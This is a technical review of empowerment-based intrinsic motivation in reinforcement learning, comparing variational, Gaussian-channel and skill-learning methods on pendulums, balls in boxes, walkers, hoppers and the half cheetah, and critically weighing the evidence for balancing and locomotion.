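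Experimenters can add noise, limit what the decoder can distinguish, or restrict which variables count as outcomes, but each remedy again relies on human judgment. None removes every trap, since a robot with a notebook could still gain a lot of empowerment by writing random symbols in it. Belikov expects similar trouble from any easily controlled object with many states, such as a switch with many settings. He proposes giving agents limited energy, so they eventually have to leave the switch to recharge.

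The number of nats that a study reports is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the noise, the units, the limits on actions, the chosen variables and the precision of the decoder. Two studies can report very different values for agents that behave alike. If the value rises during training, the agent may be gaining control, or it may only be learning a more elaborate set of small, jerky movements.

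## Model-based agents with balls in a box and a two-legged walker

In 2017, Karl and colleagues tested their model-based agents on four simulated systems. On the pendulum, the policy swung the pole up and balanced it, much as Jung and colleagues' agent had. For the other three systems (one ball in a box, four balls in a box and a two-legged walker), the agent first had to learn the physics from recorded sensor readings.

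| Task | What the agent senses | What it controls | Numbers in the learned state | Weight on empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ball | 2 position coordinates | 2 displacements | 32 | 50 |
| Four balls | 44 readings per ball | 2 forces per ball | 16 per ball | 20 |
| Walker | 24 readings | 4 torques | 64 | 60 |

The last column gives the weight on empowerment relative to the regularizer, the term that keeps the policy close to a standard normal distribution.

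### Learning the physics from sensor readings

One sensor reading often leaves out part of the state. A photograph of a swinging pendulum shows its angle but not its speed, so it isn't enough to predict the next photograph. A dynamics model therefore needs a latent state, a list of numbers that the network learns and that should contain everything relevant to what happens next. *Deep Variational Bayes Filters* (Karl, Soelch and colleagues, 2016) introduced the kind of model that the empowerment agents later used.

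The filter has three main parts. A transition network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the control. A second network turns each latent state back into sensor readings. A third, the recognition network, looks at the actual readings and corrects the prediction. In the version that Karl, Soelch and colleagues tested, one step has the form

z′ = A z + B u + C w,

where z is the latent state, u is the control and w is the correction. The matrices A, B and C change from place to place. A small network blends them from a stock of learned matrices, so the model can follow curved dynamics even though each step is linear.

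Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded data. This is a different bound from the one on empowerment, although it also uses a network in place of an unknown distribution. In simplified form it is

E[ ln p(x | z) ] − KL( q(w | x) ‖ p(w) ),

where x stands for the sensor readings and q(w | x) for the recognition network's distribution over corrections. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the readings. The second penalizes large or overly precise corrections. Without it, the network could ignore the physics and write each new state directly into w.

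The recognition network sets only the first latent state directly. Every later state passes through the transition, so an error in reconstructing the tenth image also trains the nine transitions before it. In an earlier model, the Deep Kalman Filter, the recognition network sets each state, and only the KL term trains the transition. Such a model can reconstruct every image well from a state that contains no velocity. *Beta DVBF* (2019), which builds on the newer filter, gives the same reason for its better predictions.

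The pendulum test used 500 training sequences of 15 images, each 16×16 pixels, recorded under random torques. Karl, Soelch and colleagues then checked how well a linear regression could recover the true angle and angular velocity from the latent state. The new filter and the Deep Kalman Filter had both learned the angle, but the new filter's latent state explained about 92% of the variation in angular velocity, compared with 3.5% for the Deep Kalman Filter's. The new filter could also continue a sequence plausibly for 45 steps, three times the length of its training sequences. In a second test, a ball bounced around a box, and four latent numbers came to represent its position and velocity.

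For the empowerment experiments, Karl and colleagues changed how the filter combines its two Gaussian estimates of the latent state, one from the transition and one from the newest reading. It now weights each by its precision. Suppose the transition puts one latent number at 2.0 with a variance of 0.01, and the reading puts it at 2.3 with a variance of 0.04. The combined estimate is 2.06, much closer to the transition's estimate, which is four times as precise. The filter keeps running after training to stop the latent state from drifting away from the simulator's true state, and the policy uses that latent state to choose each action.

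The learned model also supplies the noise that keeps empowerment finite, because the transition network outputs a variance along with each prediction, so nobody has to choose a noise level by hand. The drawback is that the noise depends on how well the network has learned each part of the world.

### One ball

The single-ball task is a two-dimensional version of the ball-on-a-line task. Each control adds directly to the ball's position, and a wall absorbs any push into it. A ball that moves at random tends to get stuck at the walls.

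The trained policy pushes the ball away from the walls toward the center. This push levels off once the ball is far enough in. Karl and colleagues explain that empowerment is constant wherever the ball cannot reach a wall within the planning horizon, so no position in that region is better than another. A longer horizon would shrink the region.

This ball probably keeps moving where empowerment is flat, unlike a greedy gridworld agent, which stops. With no differences in empowerment to follow, only the regularizer influences the policy. Half of all samples from a standard normal distribution, once squashed into the allowed range, exceed 59% of the maximum push in one direction or the other. The regularizer should therefore make the ball wander around the middle.

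Karl and colleagues also used this task to check their shortcut of adding up one-step empowerment. They trained a second policy on ten-step empowerment, and the two policies produced very similar histograms of the ball's position. This supports the shortcut in an empty box, which is the easiest case because where one push has its full effect, ten pushes usually do too. The shortcut is more likely to matter for a walker, which has to coordinate several torques to take a single step. They did not repeat the check on the walker or the four balls.

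Even so, the single-ball result is fairly convincing. Theory predicts it, the random policy behaves differently, and a second way of measuring empowerment gives the same result. The agent also had to learn from data that walls absorb pushes. But the behavior is very simple, and any rule that sent the ball inward near a wall would look the same.

### Four balls with laser rangefinders

In the next task, four balls share the box. Each ball senses its own position and velocity (four numbers) and 40 distances to its surroundings from a laser rangefinder. It moves by applying a force, which changes its velocity first and its position only later. The balls use the same trained networks, but each has its own latent state and chooses its own actions without communicating with the others.

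Karl and colleagues compared the trained balls with balls that received random forces. The trained balls stayed farther from the walls. They were closer to one another on average, yet they collided less often. The map of their average actions at each position looked essentially like that of the single ball. Each ball still tended to move toward the center, even though the other three were moving obstacles outside its control.

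The reduced distance between the balls is the most interesting result, and Karl and colleagues give two reasons for it. One is that balls that leave the walls would end up closer together even if they could not detect one another, because two random points on the walls of a square are on average 0.74 side lengths apart, while two random points anywhere inside are 0.52 apart.

The other reason is that the same small movement changes more laser readings when another ball is close, which makes different forces easier to tell apart. If the 40 beams are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart. Each ball has a radius of 0.66 units, so a ball whose center is 2 units away covers about 39 degrees of the view and blocks about four beams. At 6 units, it covers about 13 degrees and blocks one or two. If the sensing ball moves sideways by 0.1 units, the nearer ball shifts by almost 3 degrees in its view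 and the farther one by only 1 degree. When a ball moves out of a beam, that reading jumps from the distance to the ball to the distance to whatever lies behind it.

The sensor creates this attraction. If a ball could sense only its own position and velocity, its neighbors would affect its empowerment only by getting in its way, so it would have no reason to approach them. The attraction of the movable box in the gridworld also depended on the sensor, but there the agent gained by moving the box. A ball gains by changing what it senses, without affecting its neighbor, so a fixed post might attract it in the same way. The reward has no term for being near other balls, though the four balls might appear to someone watching to have a tendency to gather.

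The learned model probably gives the laser readings more weight. It uses a single noise level for all 44 readings, so the 40 laser readings will account for most of the reconstruction error if all the readings have similar scales. The latent state will then mostly describe what the lasers detect, and empowerment measures the agent's influence over that state.

Karl and colleagues did not train a version without the laser, so the size of each effect is unknown. The histograms clearly support wall avoidance. They also support the smaller distances between balls, but these could come from an attraction between balls or from a shared attraction to the center. Karl and colleagues describe the result in their conclusion as "distributing moving balls in a box", even though the balls ended up closer together.

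### A walker that stands

The last task uses BipedalWalker, a standard test environment from OpenAI's Gym collection. The body is a head on two legs, each with a hip and a knee, and the agent sets the four joint torques. Its 24 readings cover the head, the legs, contact with the ground, velocity and laser distances. The empowerment agent did not receive the environment's own reward, which adds points for moving forward and deducts them for falling, tilting the head and using a lot of torque.

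According to Karl and colleagues, the agent learned to balance. They explain that a walker can still move its legs after tripping, but doing so has little other effect, so falling reduces its empowerment. The same argument explained the bicycle example.

They do not report any walking, although the environment's own reward is for walking. There are good reasons not to expect it. The readings include velocity but not horizontal position, so apart from differences in the terrain, they are much the same after the walker travels ten meters as when it stays put. Distance traveled therefore barely counts as an outcome. Walking could still increase empowerment if torques had more effect on a moving body than on a standing one, but it also risks a fall. The summed one-step reward also does not count places that take more than one time step to reach.

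The evidence for balancing is thin, just a few snapshots and a description. There are no figures for how long the walker stayed up, how often it fell or how it compared with a walker given random torques. You also can't tell from a snapshot whether the walker is actively balancing or has a wide stance that stays up by itself. Jung and colleagues gave better evidence of balance for their much simpler bicycle. The missing scores matter more because the walker is the more ambitious test, with a larger body and learned physics.

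### Repeated runs and the regularizer

The experiments share some weaknesses. Training starts from random network weights, and the same code can produce noticeably different policies from one run to the next. The appendix lists network sizes and settings, but no random seeds or repeated runs for any task. Readers cannot tell whether the maps and histograms show a typical policy or the best of several. A 2018 talk by van der Smagt, in *on variational inference and optimal control*, covers the same work with demonstrations of the balls before and after training, but no further measurements. (Van der Smagt was one of Karl's coauthors.)

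Another complication is that the policy's objective includes a regularizer as well as empowerment. The weight on empowerment differs between tasks, and for the pendulum it rose from 5 to 2,000 during training. Karl and colleagues do not show results for other weights.

The regularizer probably didn't produce the main results. By itself it would lead to random actions, which are the baseline in the ball tasks and leave balls at the walls. Random torques would presumably topple the walker too. Since the regularizer works against wall avoidance and balance, empowerment must have been strong enough to outweigh it. However, the regularizer may have suppressed behavior that requires precise timing, such as a steady gait.

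The agents learned their policies entirely inside the model, and the policies then worked in the actual simulator. This counts in the method's favor, because an agent that had merely exploited errors in its model would probably have failed there.

### Exploring to improve the model

In these experiments the model learns from a data set, and the agent uses the model to learn a policy. Without that data set, an agent would have to collect the data itself. Maximizing empowerment is a poor way to do that, because the agent goes where it has already learned it has influence and may never learn what it could do elsewhere.

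Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration via Empowerment Gain*, addressed this by changing the reward so that the agent seeks experiences that improve its estimate of empowerment. The agent is drawn to a new area only while it is still learning about its influence there. In simple gridworlds, it explored the whole space but spent more effort where it had more control. It avoided traps that would limit what it could do and areas with random outcomes.

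This behavior seems more useful than staying in the middle of a box, but the test worlds were again small. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* notes that the method needs a finite set of actions and that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the horizon. The same two obstacles first led researchers to variational estimates. Becker-Ehmck's doctoral thesis, *Latent State-Space Models for Control* (2022), describes the empowerment-gain work as still at "a theoretical and conceptual stage", whereas its work on learning models and controlling robots with them had reached real machines.

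In *Empowerment under Uncertainty*, Obst, Weigend and Graf take a related approach with continuous actions. Their method uses a learned dynamics model to adjust 100 sample actions until they approximate the best source distribution. The agent's reward grows with its estimated empowerment and with the uncertainty of that estimate, but drops to zero where the estimate is very low, so that the agent does not seek out uncontrollable noise. The researchers describe the behavior in early experiments as diverse and structured, but had not finished comparing the method with other exploration methods.

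Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) show in *From Curiosity to Competence* that an agent driven by empowerment alone can explore very badly. Their gridworld contains deadly lava and slippery ice, and the agent has to leave its starting room through a narrow gap between walls and lava. The first agent counted the results of its actions in a table and computed one-step empowerment exactly. In five runs of 10,000 steps, it stayed where it started, so it never died but discovered almost nothing.

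This happens because the agent's model treats every next state as equally likely until the agent has tried an action. Untried actions therefore all look the same, and unvisited places appear to offer no influence. The starting state looks better as soon as the agent has learned what its actions do there. An agent that instead sought information about its model explored the most, but it often slipped on the ice and died in the lava. Adding the two rewards worked best, because that agent explored most of the world and made more discoveries per death.

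### World models learned from pixels

Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a model of its world from images and trains its policy inside that model. With empowerment as its only reward, this agent explored every part of the starting room, which the table-based agent had not done. But it never got through the gap in a million steps, while agents with the other rewards did.

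This reward only approximated empowerment. Finding the best source distribution at every step would have taken too much computation, so Mantiuk and colleagues calculated the mutual information as if the agent picked its actions uniformly at random. This is a reasonable substitute in most cells for an agent with only three actions (turn left, turn right and move forward). It could be less accurate for a body with many joints, where many random combinations of torques have similar effects.

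Other work gives empowerment a smaller role in agents that learn from images. In *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-based RL*, it helps the model represent the parts of an image that matter for control and ignore distractions. The method in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) uses empowerment to guide exploration while it improves a causal model, but then trains its policy with a curiosity reward. *Information is Power* comes closer to an agent without a task. Its agent uses a deep variational Bayes filter and learns from images to find moving objects and control them. But it is rewarded for making the states it visits more predictable, which is related to control but is not empowerment.

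*Planning for Empowerment in Visual Environments*, a set of undated slides by Li, describes the most direct attempt to move empowerment from small worlds to simulated bodies seen through a camera. Li's agent received only images from six tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that includes a one-legged hopper, an acrobot and a quadruped. The agent learned a world model and then practiced inside it. Its reward was the mutual information between its action sequences and the model's later states, and it used no separate source distribution to maximize this quantity.

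Li computed this quantity from the model's latent states rather than from raw images, because an agent could produce widely varied images just by spinning around. To test what the agent had learned, Li added task rewards to the recorded experience and trained a new policy on it inside the world model. The slides describe successful adaptation to several tasks, in some cases without further practice in the simulator. This result shows how useful the collected experience was, but it doesn't evaluate the agent's unrewarded behavior.

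The quadruped learned many movements while lying upside down but seldom got onto its feet. Li attributes this to a lack of temporal abstraction, since the agent plans in single small actions rather than larger units such as "roll over". Getting up takes a long, coordinated effort that may not increase the agent's influence until it is finished.

The quadruped may also have had little to gain by standing. On its back, it can move its legs freely because they carry no weight, and the camera sees every movement. This weakens the explanation for the two-legged walker's balance, because a fallen walker can still move its joints too, and its 24 readings include joint angles and speeds. Falling lowers its empowerment only if it loses more influence over its head, velocity and contact with the ground than it may gain over its legs. That seems plausible, but Karl and colleagues did not publish the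 values needed to check this.

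## Gaussian-channel agents compared with variational ones

An agent would not need a decoder if its actions affected the world only through a linear map with Gaussian noise, because a short formula gives the capacity of such a channel. No walking body is linear, but many systems are nearly linear over a fraction of a second and under modest forces. Salge, Glackin and Polani applied the formula in 2013 to a pendulum whose equations they knew. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Latent-GCE (latent Gaussian channel empowerment), in which agents learn the linear map from experience.

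### Learning the channel

Latent-GCE models the world as

z′ = G(z) b + noise.

Here z is the encoded current state, b is an encoded sequence of H actions, and z′ is the encoded state H steps later. The channel matrix G(z) depends on the state, so the model is linear in the actions but not in the state. It can represent a pendulum that responds more to a torque at the top than at the bottom, as long as doubling the torque doubles its effect in each place.

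Training repeats five steps:

1. The behavior policy acts, and the agent records start states, action sequences and the states they led to.
2. Encoder networks compress each state and each action sequence into a list of numbers. Other networks reconstruct the originals from these lists, and training reduces the reconstruction error so that the lists keep the important information.
3. Another network reads z and outputs every entry of G(z). Training reduces the squared distance between G(z) b and the encoded state that actually followed. The same error also trains the encoders, which pushes them toward coordinates in which actions have linear effects.
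4. The agent computes the capacity of the fitted channel at each state it visited.
5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm uses that capacity as the reward and updates the behavior policy.

For systems with a few clean readings, such as a ball or a pendulum, Zhao and colleagues skip the encoders and fit the map to the raw readings. The method needs no source network, because the best source for a Gaussian channel is Gaussian and the capacity calculation gives its variances. It therefore trains only a channel model and a policy, while a variational method trains a source, a decoder and a policy.

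### Water-filling with two directions

A channel matrix usually mixes everything together, with each action affecting several outcomes. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, untangles it into separate directions. Each direction pairs one combination of actions with one combination of outcomes, and the directions do not interfere with each other. Direction i has a gain λᵢ, the outcome variance that one unit of action variance produces, relative to the noise. Engineers call the action variance "power", and the agent has a total power P to divide among the directions:

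E = max Σ ½ ln(1 + λᵢ pᵢ), where the powers pᵢ add up to P.

The solution is pᵢ = max(μ − 1/λᵢ, 0), with the same μ for every direction. It is called water-filling because μ is like the level that an amount P of water reaches in a tank with an uneven floor, where the floor height in each direction is 1/λᵢ.

Suppose a ball lies in a shallow groove. Pushes along the groove have a gain of 10 and pushes across it a gain of 2, so the floor heights are 0.1 and 0.5. With a total power of P = 1, the water rises to 0.8. The source puts 0.7 of its power along the groove and 0.3 across it, and empowerment is ½ ln 8 + ½ ln 1.6, about 1.27 nats. An even split would give 1.24 nats, and putting all the power along the groove would give 1.20.

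A weaker agent with P = 0.3 fills the tank only to 0.4, which is below the floor for pushes across the groove. It spends all its power along the groove and has 0.69 nats. Now suppose walls block all movement across the groove at some other spot. The stronger agent has 1.20 nats there and would rather be in the open. The weaker agent has 0.69 nats in both places and no reason to move. The power budget is therefore another setting that can decide which states look better. (In the standard formula, the gain is the square of the singular value. Zhao and colleagues print the singular value without the square, which would compress the differences between strong and weak directions.)

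Zhao and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, in contrast to a variational bound, which can only be too low. That is true if the world is a linear Gaussian channel. Otherwise, the formula gives the exact capacity of an approximation, which can be higher or lower than the real capacity. The noise is a particular weak point, because the formula uses the same noise level everywhere and the training error includes no estimate of it. If gusts made outcomes in one corner of a room unpredictable, the fitted map there could stay the same, and so would the empowerment estimate. The dynamics model that Karl and colleagues used predicts a variance for each state, so it can at least represent that unpredictability.

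### Pendulums and a cart

Zhao and colleagues first trained agents on a ball in a box and on a pendulum. They compared Latent-GCE with their own runs of the two variational methods, one from Mohamed and Rezende and the other from Karl and colleagues. They measured the average squared distance from the best position, which is the center of the box for the ball and the upright angle for the pendulum. All three methods brought the ball to the center, but only Latent-GCE consistently got the pendulum upright and kept it there.

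On the pendulum, the empowerment map settled within about 200,000 simulation steps and the behavior policy after about a million. This order makes sense because the policy has no stable target until the map stops changing.

The cart-pole is a pole hinged to a cart, which the agent can push left or right over a limited distance. The researchers compared the empowerment agent with agents explicitly rewarded for keeping the pole upright. One lost points in proportion to the squared angle from vertical, and another earned a point whenever the pole was within 18 degrees of vertical. The empowerment agent reached a similar final performance and learned about as fast as the agent with the squared-angle penalty, even though all the agents were scored by the squared angle. This is probably the most convincing Latent-GCE result for control, because the comparison was with a reward written for the task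 rather than with a random policy.

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues rewarded a ball both for empowerment and for reaching a goal on the other side of a thick wall. The wall had two tunnels, a narrow one nearby and a wider one farther away. Empowerment was lower inside the tunnels because the ball kept bumping into their sides. The more weight the researchers gave empowerment relative to the goal reward, the more often the ball took the longer route through the wide tunnel.

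### Control from images

For the image test, the agent saw the pendulum only as 64×64-pixel pictures, two consecutive frames at a time so that it could infer the speed. Zhao and colleagues checked the learned channel by starting the pendulum upright, applying different torque sequences and turning the predicted latent states into pictures. These pictures matched what happened in the simulator.

The resulting empowerment map was close to the one calculated from the equations of motion, and the trained policy swung the pendulum up from the bottom and balanced it. Mohamed and Rezende's method, trained on the same images, did not give the upright position a high value. A pendulum is harder than the gridworlds in their own image experiments, but the images show only the pole, so the encoder has little irrelevant detail to filter out.

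### A hopper that stands

The only legged body in the study was the hopper from OpenAI's Gym collection, a torso on a single leg with three motors. The agent estimated its influence 64 steps ahead, so each sequence contained 192 torques, which the encoder compressed into 32 numbers. Zhao and colleagues measured the torso's average height over 200-step episodes. The trained hopper stayed at about 1, which is a standing position, while a hopper with random torques always fell over.

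Episodes had a fixed length even if the agent fell, so it could not have learned to stand just to collect reward for longer. The policy also gave little weight to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for only a quarter as much as an immediate one, so nearly all the foresight came from the 64-step empowerment estimate.

This is better evidence of balance than the snapshots of the two-legged walker, because it includes a measurement and a baseline. But 200 steps last only 1.6 seconds in the standard version of this environment. The result shows that the hopper doesn't topple straight away, but not that it could stand for a minute or recover from a shove.

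Zhao and colleagues do not report any locomotion. They expected the agent to balance in a position from which it could move freely left and right, but torso height does not indicate whether it then moved. There is little reason to think it did, because the hopper has the same influence wherever it stands on a flat floor, and its standard readings, like the walker's, omit horizontal position. In all of these experiments, "stabilization" meant reaching one favorable pose or place and staying there.

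### Accuracy, stability and sample use

Zhao and colleagues also compared empowerment maps from five estimators: Latent-GCE, the two variational methods and two methods designed for learning skills. In the box, all five maps were correct, with high values in the middle and low values at the walls. On the pendulum, only Latent-GCE and the method of Karl and colleagues produced maps close to the calculated one, and the Latent-GCE map was smoother.

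To test training stability, each estimator was trained with ten random seeds. Because the methods report empowerment on different scales, the variation between runs was measured relative to the average value. Latent-GCE settled faster and varied less. A small spread shows only that the runs agree with one another, so it has to be read together with the maps.

They also report that Latent-GCE needs fewer samples, and support this with training curves rather than a count of the steps each method needed to reach a given accuracy. An advantage is plausible because fitting a linear map is an ordinary regression problem, while a variational decoder has to keep up with a source that changes during training. However, Ji and colleagues point out in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that Latent-GCE depends on the agent having tried enough different action sequences in the states with high empowerment. This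 is harder for bodies with more joints.

The researchers who proposed the winning method also made the comparisons. One comparison conflicts with an earlier result from Karl and colleagues, who reported that their policy reliably swung the pendulum up. Other training settings could easily give worse results, so the failure in the newer comparison may be due more to tuning than to the method.

### The check in *Scaling Empowered Agents*

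Six years later, Ji and colleagues rebuilt Latent-GCE and Mohamed and Rezende's variational method as baselines. Before using them on larger problems, they trained both methods on the ball and the pendulum and compared the resulting maps with a reference. Latent-GCE gave the highest values to the center of the box and to the upright pendulum, but the rebuilt variational method didn't give its highest values to either.

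| Method | Ball map, Zhao and colleagues | Pendulum map, Zhao and colleagues | Ball map, Ji and colleagues | Pendulum map, Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-GCE | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Karl and colleagues | correct | correct | not tested | not tested |
| Mohamed and Rezende | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Ji and colleagues describe their result as reproducing the earlier one. This is true for the pendulum but not for the ball, where the variational method was also correct in the earlier study. Each map in the newer check comes from a single training run. This matters less for Latent-GCE, because the ten-seed results support the same conclusion. But the variational method is known to be unstable, so one bad run is weak evidence that it always fails.

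Mohamed and Rezende never released their code, so both groups had to write their own versions and may have made different choices. The pendulum reference was a linearized calculation, which slightly favors a linear method. This bias probably doesn't affect the main result, since Jung and colleagues found the same peak at the upright position without assuming linearity.

### Why one variational method worked better

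The variational agent of Karl and colleagues found the center of the box using the same variational bound as the method in the newer check, so the bound alone cannot explain the failure in that check. The two methods differ in how many actions the decoder has to predict and in how the source learns.

Long action sequences are hard to decode. Suppose a ball on a line makes several independent pushes, each with a variance of 1, and a sensor reads where it ends up, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The end point reveals only the sum of the pushes. Mohamed and Rezende's decoder infers each push from the end point and the push just before it, so it cannot keep track of the sum so far. With one push, the bound is exact, at 2.31 nats. With 5 pushes, the best such decoder captures about 0.7 nats of the 3.1 that the end point carries, and with 30 pushes, about 0.5 of 4.0. Repeating the same push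 throughout a sequence could make decoding easier, but the source would have to learn to do this in training.

A loose bound can still rank states correctly. Karl and colleagues used a decoder with a similar structure in their ten-step test, and the ball in that test went to the center too.

The training of the source is a more likely cause. In a gridworld, the decoder outputs probabilities, so its score, which is a logarithm, cannot exceed zero. With continuous actions, it outputs a probability density, which has no upper limit. A decoder that outputs a standard deviation of 0.01 can score up to 3.7 nats for each number it predicts, or about 220 nats for the 60 numbers in a sequence of 30 two-dimensional pushes. The source then weights each sequence by the exponential of its score. If the decoder is overconfident about a few sequences, the source concentrates on them, the agent tries them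 more often, and the decoder becomes even more confident.

Mohamed and Rezende constrained the source distribution by limiting its entropy, but they compared their empowerment maps with exact ones only in gridworlds. In larger simulations, Ji and colleagues found that source updates were unstable and spoiled the data the agent collected. Empowerment values were also very large early in training. Ji and colleagues gave the variational method a horizon of 30 steps, compared with 100 for Latent-GCE, and replaced negative estimates with zero.

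Karl and colleagues instead train the source through the dynamics model, so it also gets feedback on actions the agent has not tried. Mohamed and Rezende sketched this version in an appendix in 2015, but left their model-based variants out of the main paper because they found them less efficient. Nobody seems to have compared the two ways of training the source with the same horizon and model, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

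### Sensitivity and balance

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason why so many different estimators lead to balancing: empowerment measures how sensitive the future is to the agent's actions.

The Gaussian-channel calculation starts from known equations of motion. It follows the path the system would take if the agent did nothing, and works out how a tiny action at each moment would change later states. By the chain rule, each of these effects is a product of the local derivatives along the path. Collecting the effects in a matrix gives a linear Gaussian channel, whose capacity can be found by water-filling. For continuous time, the calculation uses ever shorter time steps, and the estimate is shown to converge.

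A variant that measures the effect of a single early action on the distant future gives what Tiomkin and colleagues call control Lyapunov exponents. An ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which a tiny difference between two starting points grows. The control version counts only differences that the agent can cause.

Changing a one-meter pendulum's angular velocity by 0.1 radians per second changes its angle half a second later by about 4.2 degrees if it started upright, but by only 1.8 degrees if it started at the bottom. The effect is 2.3 times as large at the top because gravity amplifies it there. When sensor noise is small, this factor adds about ln 2.3, or 0.83 nats, to empowerment.

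Tiomkin and colleagues tested a greedy agent on this pendulum, with a motor that could supply about a tenth of the torque needed to hold the pole horizontal. The agent looked only half a second ahead, yet it pumped energy into the swing for roughly 13 seconds until the pole reached the top. After that, it needed only very small torques. It also balanced a cart-pole, and a double pendulum whose only motor was at the joint between its two links.

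The double pendulum is the same kind of system as Jung and colleagues' acrobot. The acrobot's handstand was hard to interpret because the agent had a ready-made balancing controller among its actions. Tiomkin and colleagues' agent could only apply a torque, and it still ended up with both links upright. This removes much of the earlier doubt, although this agent also knew the equations of motion.

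The theory predicts that an empowerment agent will balance wherever it can reach and control an unstable position, but not that balancing will lead to walking. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their agent goes only to very specific points, and that greedy empowerment is unlikely to control anything as complex as a humanoid robot. They suggest combining it with goals and learned models. The theory also implies that the agent should prefer a precarious stance to a safe one, as long as it can keep its balance, because a wide, stable stance dampens the effects of its actions.

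The preference for unstable positions also depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose that, with a sensor noise of 0.1, a kick with a variance of one gives 2.31 nats of empowerment at the bottom and 3.13 at the top. If random forces with a tenth of that variance enter the same way as the kick, gravity amplifies them too. Empowerment then falls to 1.16 nats at the bottom and 1.19 at the top, so the advantage of balancing almost disappears. The capacity formula that Tiomkin and colleagues use depends only on how much the actions are amplified, so it would miss this effect.

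### Where a linear map misleads

Latent-GCE and the calculation of Tiomkin and colleagues both use linear approximations, but their estimates can disagree near a wall. When a ball touches a wall, pushes away from the wall move it and pushes into the wall do nothing. A straight line fitted to both kinds of push has half the normal slope. With a sensor noise of 0.1, that lowers the empowerment estimate from 2.31 to 1.63 nats, almost the same as the value calculated directly for a ball at a wall. Latent-GCE fits its map to real, full-size pushes, so its estimate can reflect the wall. The calculation of Tiomkin and colleagues uses tiny pushes, which can't move a ball the last centimeter to the wall, so its estimate there is the same as in open space. The same problem should arise for a foot just above the ground.

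Effects that depend on a combination of actions are harder still. In Belikov's example, a screen shows whether an agent's two choices differed. Neither choice shifts the result on average, so a linear map fitted to the raw choices has a slope of zero and the estimated empowerment is zero. Latent-GCE's action encoder could in principle learn a number that represents whether the choices differed, which would make the effect linear, but it would have to find that number from data. Tools, keys and footsteps all involve such combinations of actions. When Ji and colleagues tried Latent-GCE on larger simulated tasks, its agents barely moved a four-legged ant and did not stay near the blocks they could have pushed.

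## Locomotion from skill-based empowerment

The agents described so far learned to stand, balance and stay away from walls, but none learned to walk. Simulated bodies learned to run and hop without a task reward after researchers changed the channel's input from actions to skills. A gait requires responding to the body's position at every step, and a skill can do this.

Each training episode begins with a randomly drawn code z, which has no behavior assigned to it in advance. A policy that receives both the code and the current state controls the body for the episode. The decoder then predicts the code from the resulting states. The policy earns a reward when the decoder predicts well, and the decoder learns from the correct code.

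### The decoder's reward

In the most common version, the policy's reward in state s is

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the code in use, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. Averaged over many episodes, this reward is the variational lower bound on the mutual information between code and state.

With eight equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/8 and −ln p(z) is about 2.08 nats. If the decoder assigns the correct code a probability of 90%, the reward is 1.97. If it assigns every code 12.5%, the reward is zero, and if it assigns the correct code only 1%, the reward is −2.53. If the eight skills form four pairs, and the two skills in each pair look alike, the decoder can do no better than 50%, which gives a reward of 1.39, or ln 4. The average reward therefore indicates roughly how many of the skills differ.

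With eight skills, the objective cannot exceed ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. Once the decoder recognizes all eight, the agent gains nothing by making them more different, so eight ways of bending a knee can score as high as eight gaits.

### Options on a grid

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, trained skills in this way and called them options. Their decoder identified each option only from where it ended. They tested the method in gridworlds, a simple three-dimensional scene and a world of handwritten digits, but not on simulated bodies.

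They mainly argued for policies that react to what happens along the way. In a 25×25 grid with four rooms, random pushes moved the agent after every step. An agent that ignored its position along the way could reliably choose among only about 5 end states, while one that tracked its position could choose among about 46. Salge and colleagues had expected this difference to be small, but here it was almost tenfold.

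Using closed-loop instead of open-loop empowerment can also change which states an agent seeks. Another grid had an open square in which half the cells allowed only horizontal moves and the other half only vertical ones. A wrong move sent the agent to a corner where it got stuck for a long time. Moves sometimes failed, so an agent that couldn't observe its position soon couldn't tell which kind of cell it was on. Open-loop empowerment was highest in the corridor by that corner, so an agent maximizing it would have stayed there. The closed-loop agent learned to cross the square safely.

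The method worked with a small set of options and a linear function, but failed with neural networks unless Gregor and colleagues froze the reward for a while as the policy learned. They had more success with a second version, in which the decoder sees the final image and infers each action the agent took on the way. In a 6×6 grid with three movable blocks, this agent reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 distinguishable outcomes. Two markers that moved at random in the four-room grid did not lower its score, because it could not control them.

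### Running, hopping and falling over

Two years later, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) applied skill learning to simulated bodies in *Diversity is All You Need*. Their method, DIAYN, applies the decoder to every state along the way, which gives the policy much more frequent feedback. It also keeps all skills equally likely. When they trained the earlier method on the half cheetah, a flat running body with a front leg and a back leg, it soon sampled only a handful of its skills, because skills that already looked distinct were chosen more often and so got more practice.

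The third change is a bonus for acting randomly. The full objective is

I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z),

where the second term is the entropy of the actions that a skill takes in a given state. Eysenbach and colleagues recognized that a tiny difference is enough to tell two skills apart. A skill that acts randomly and still stays recognizable has to keep well away from the others, or its own randomness would carry it into their states. In practice they gave this term a weight of 0.1.

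Eysenbach and colleagues gave their agents no measure of distance and no preference for movement. The half cheetah learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but it learned no skill for walking in a straight line.

This is real locomotion, well beyond the standing achieved by the empowerment-seeking walker and hopper. One reason may be that those agents needed only a single favorable state, while a skill learner needs many states that look different. If the readings include velocity, running at a particular speed makes a skill easy to recognize.

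In several benchmarks, one of the skills solved the official task, although finding that skill still required the task's reward. Further training from the best skill was also faster than training a new network on all three bodies, not counting the earlier practice without a reward. The evidence for the gaits is mostly pictures and videos, which show that useful skills appeared but give little idea of how many of the others were useless.

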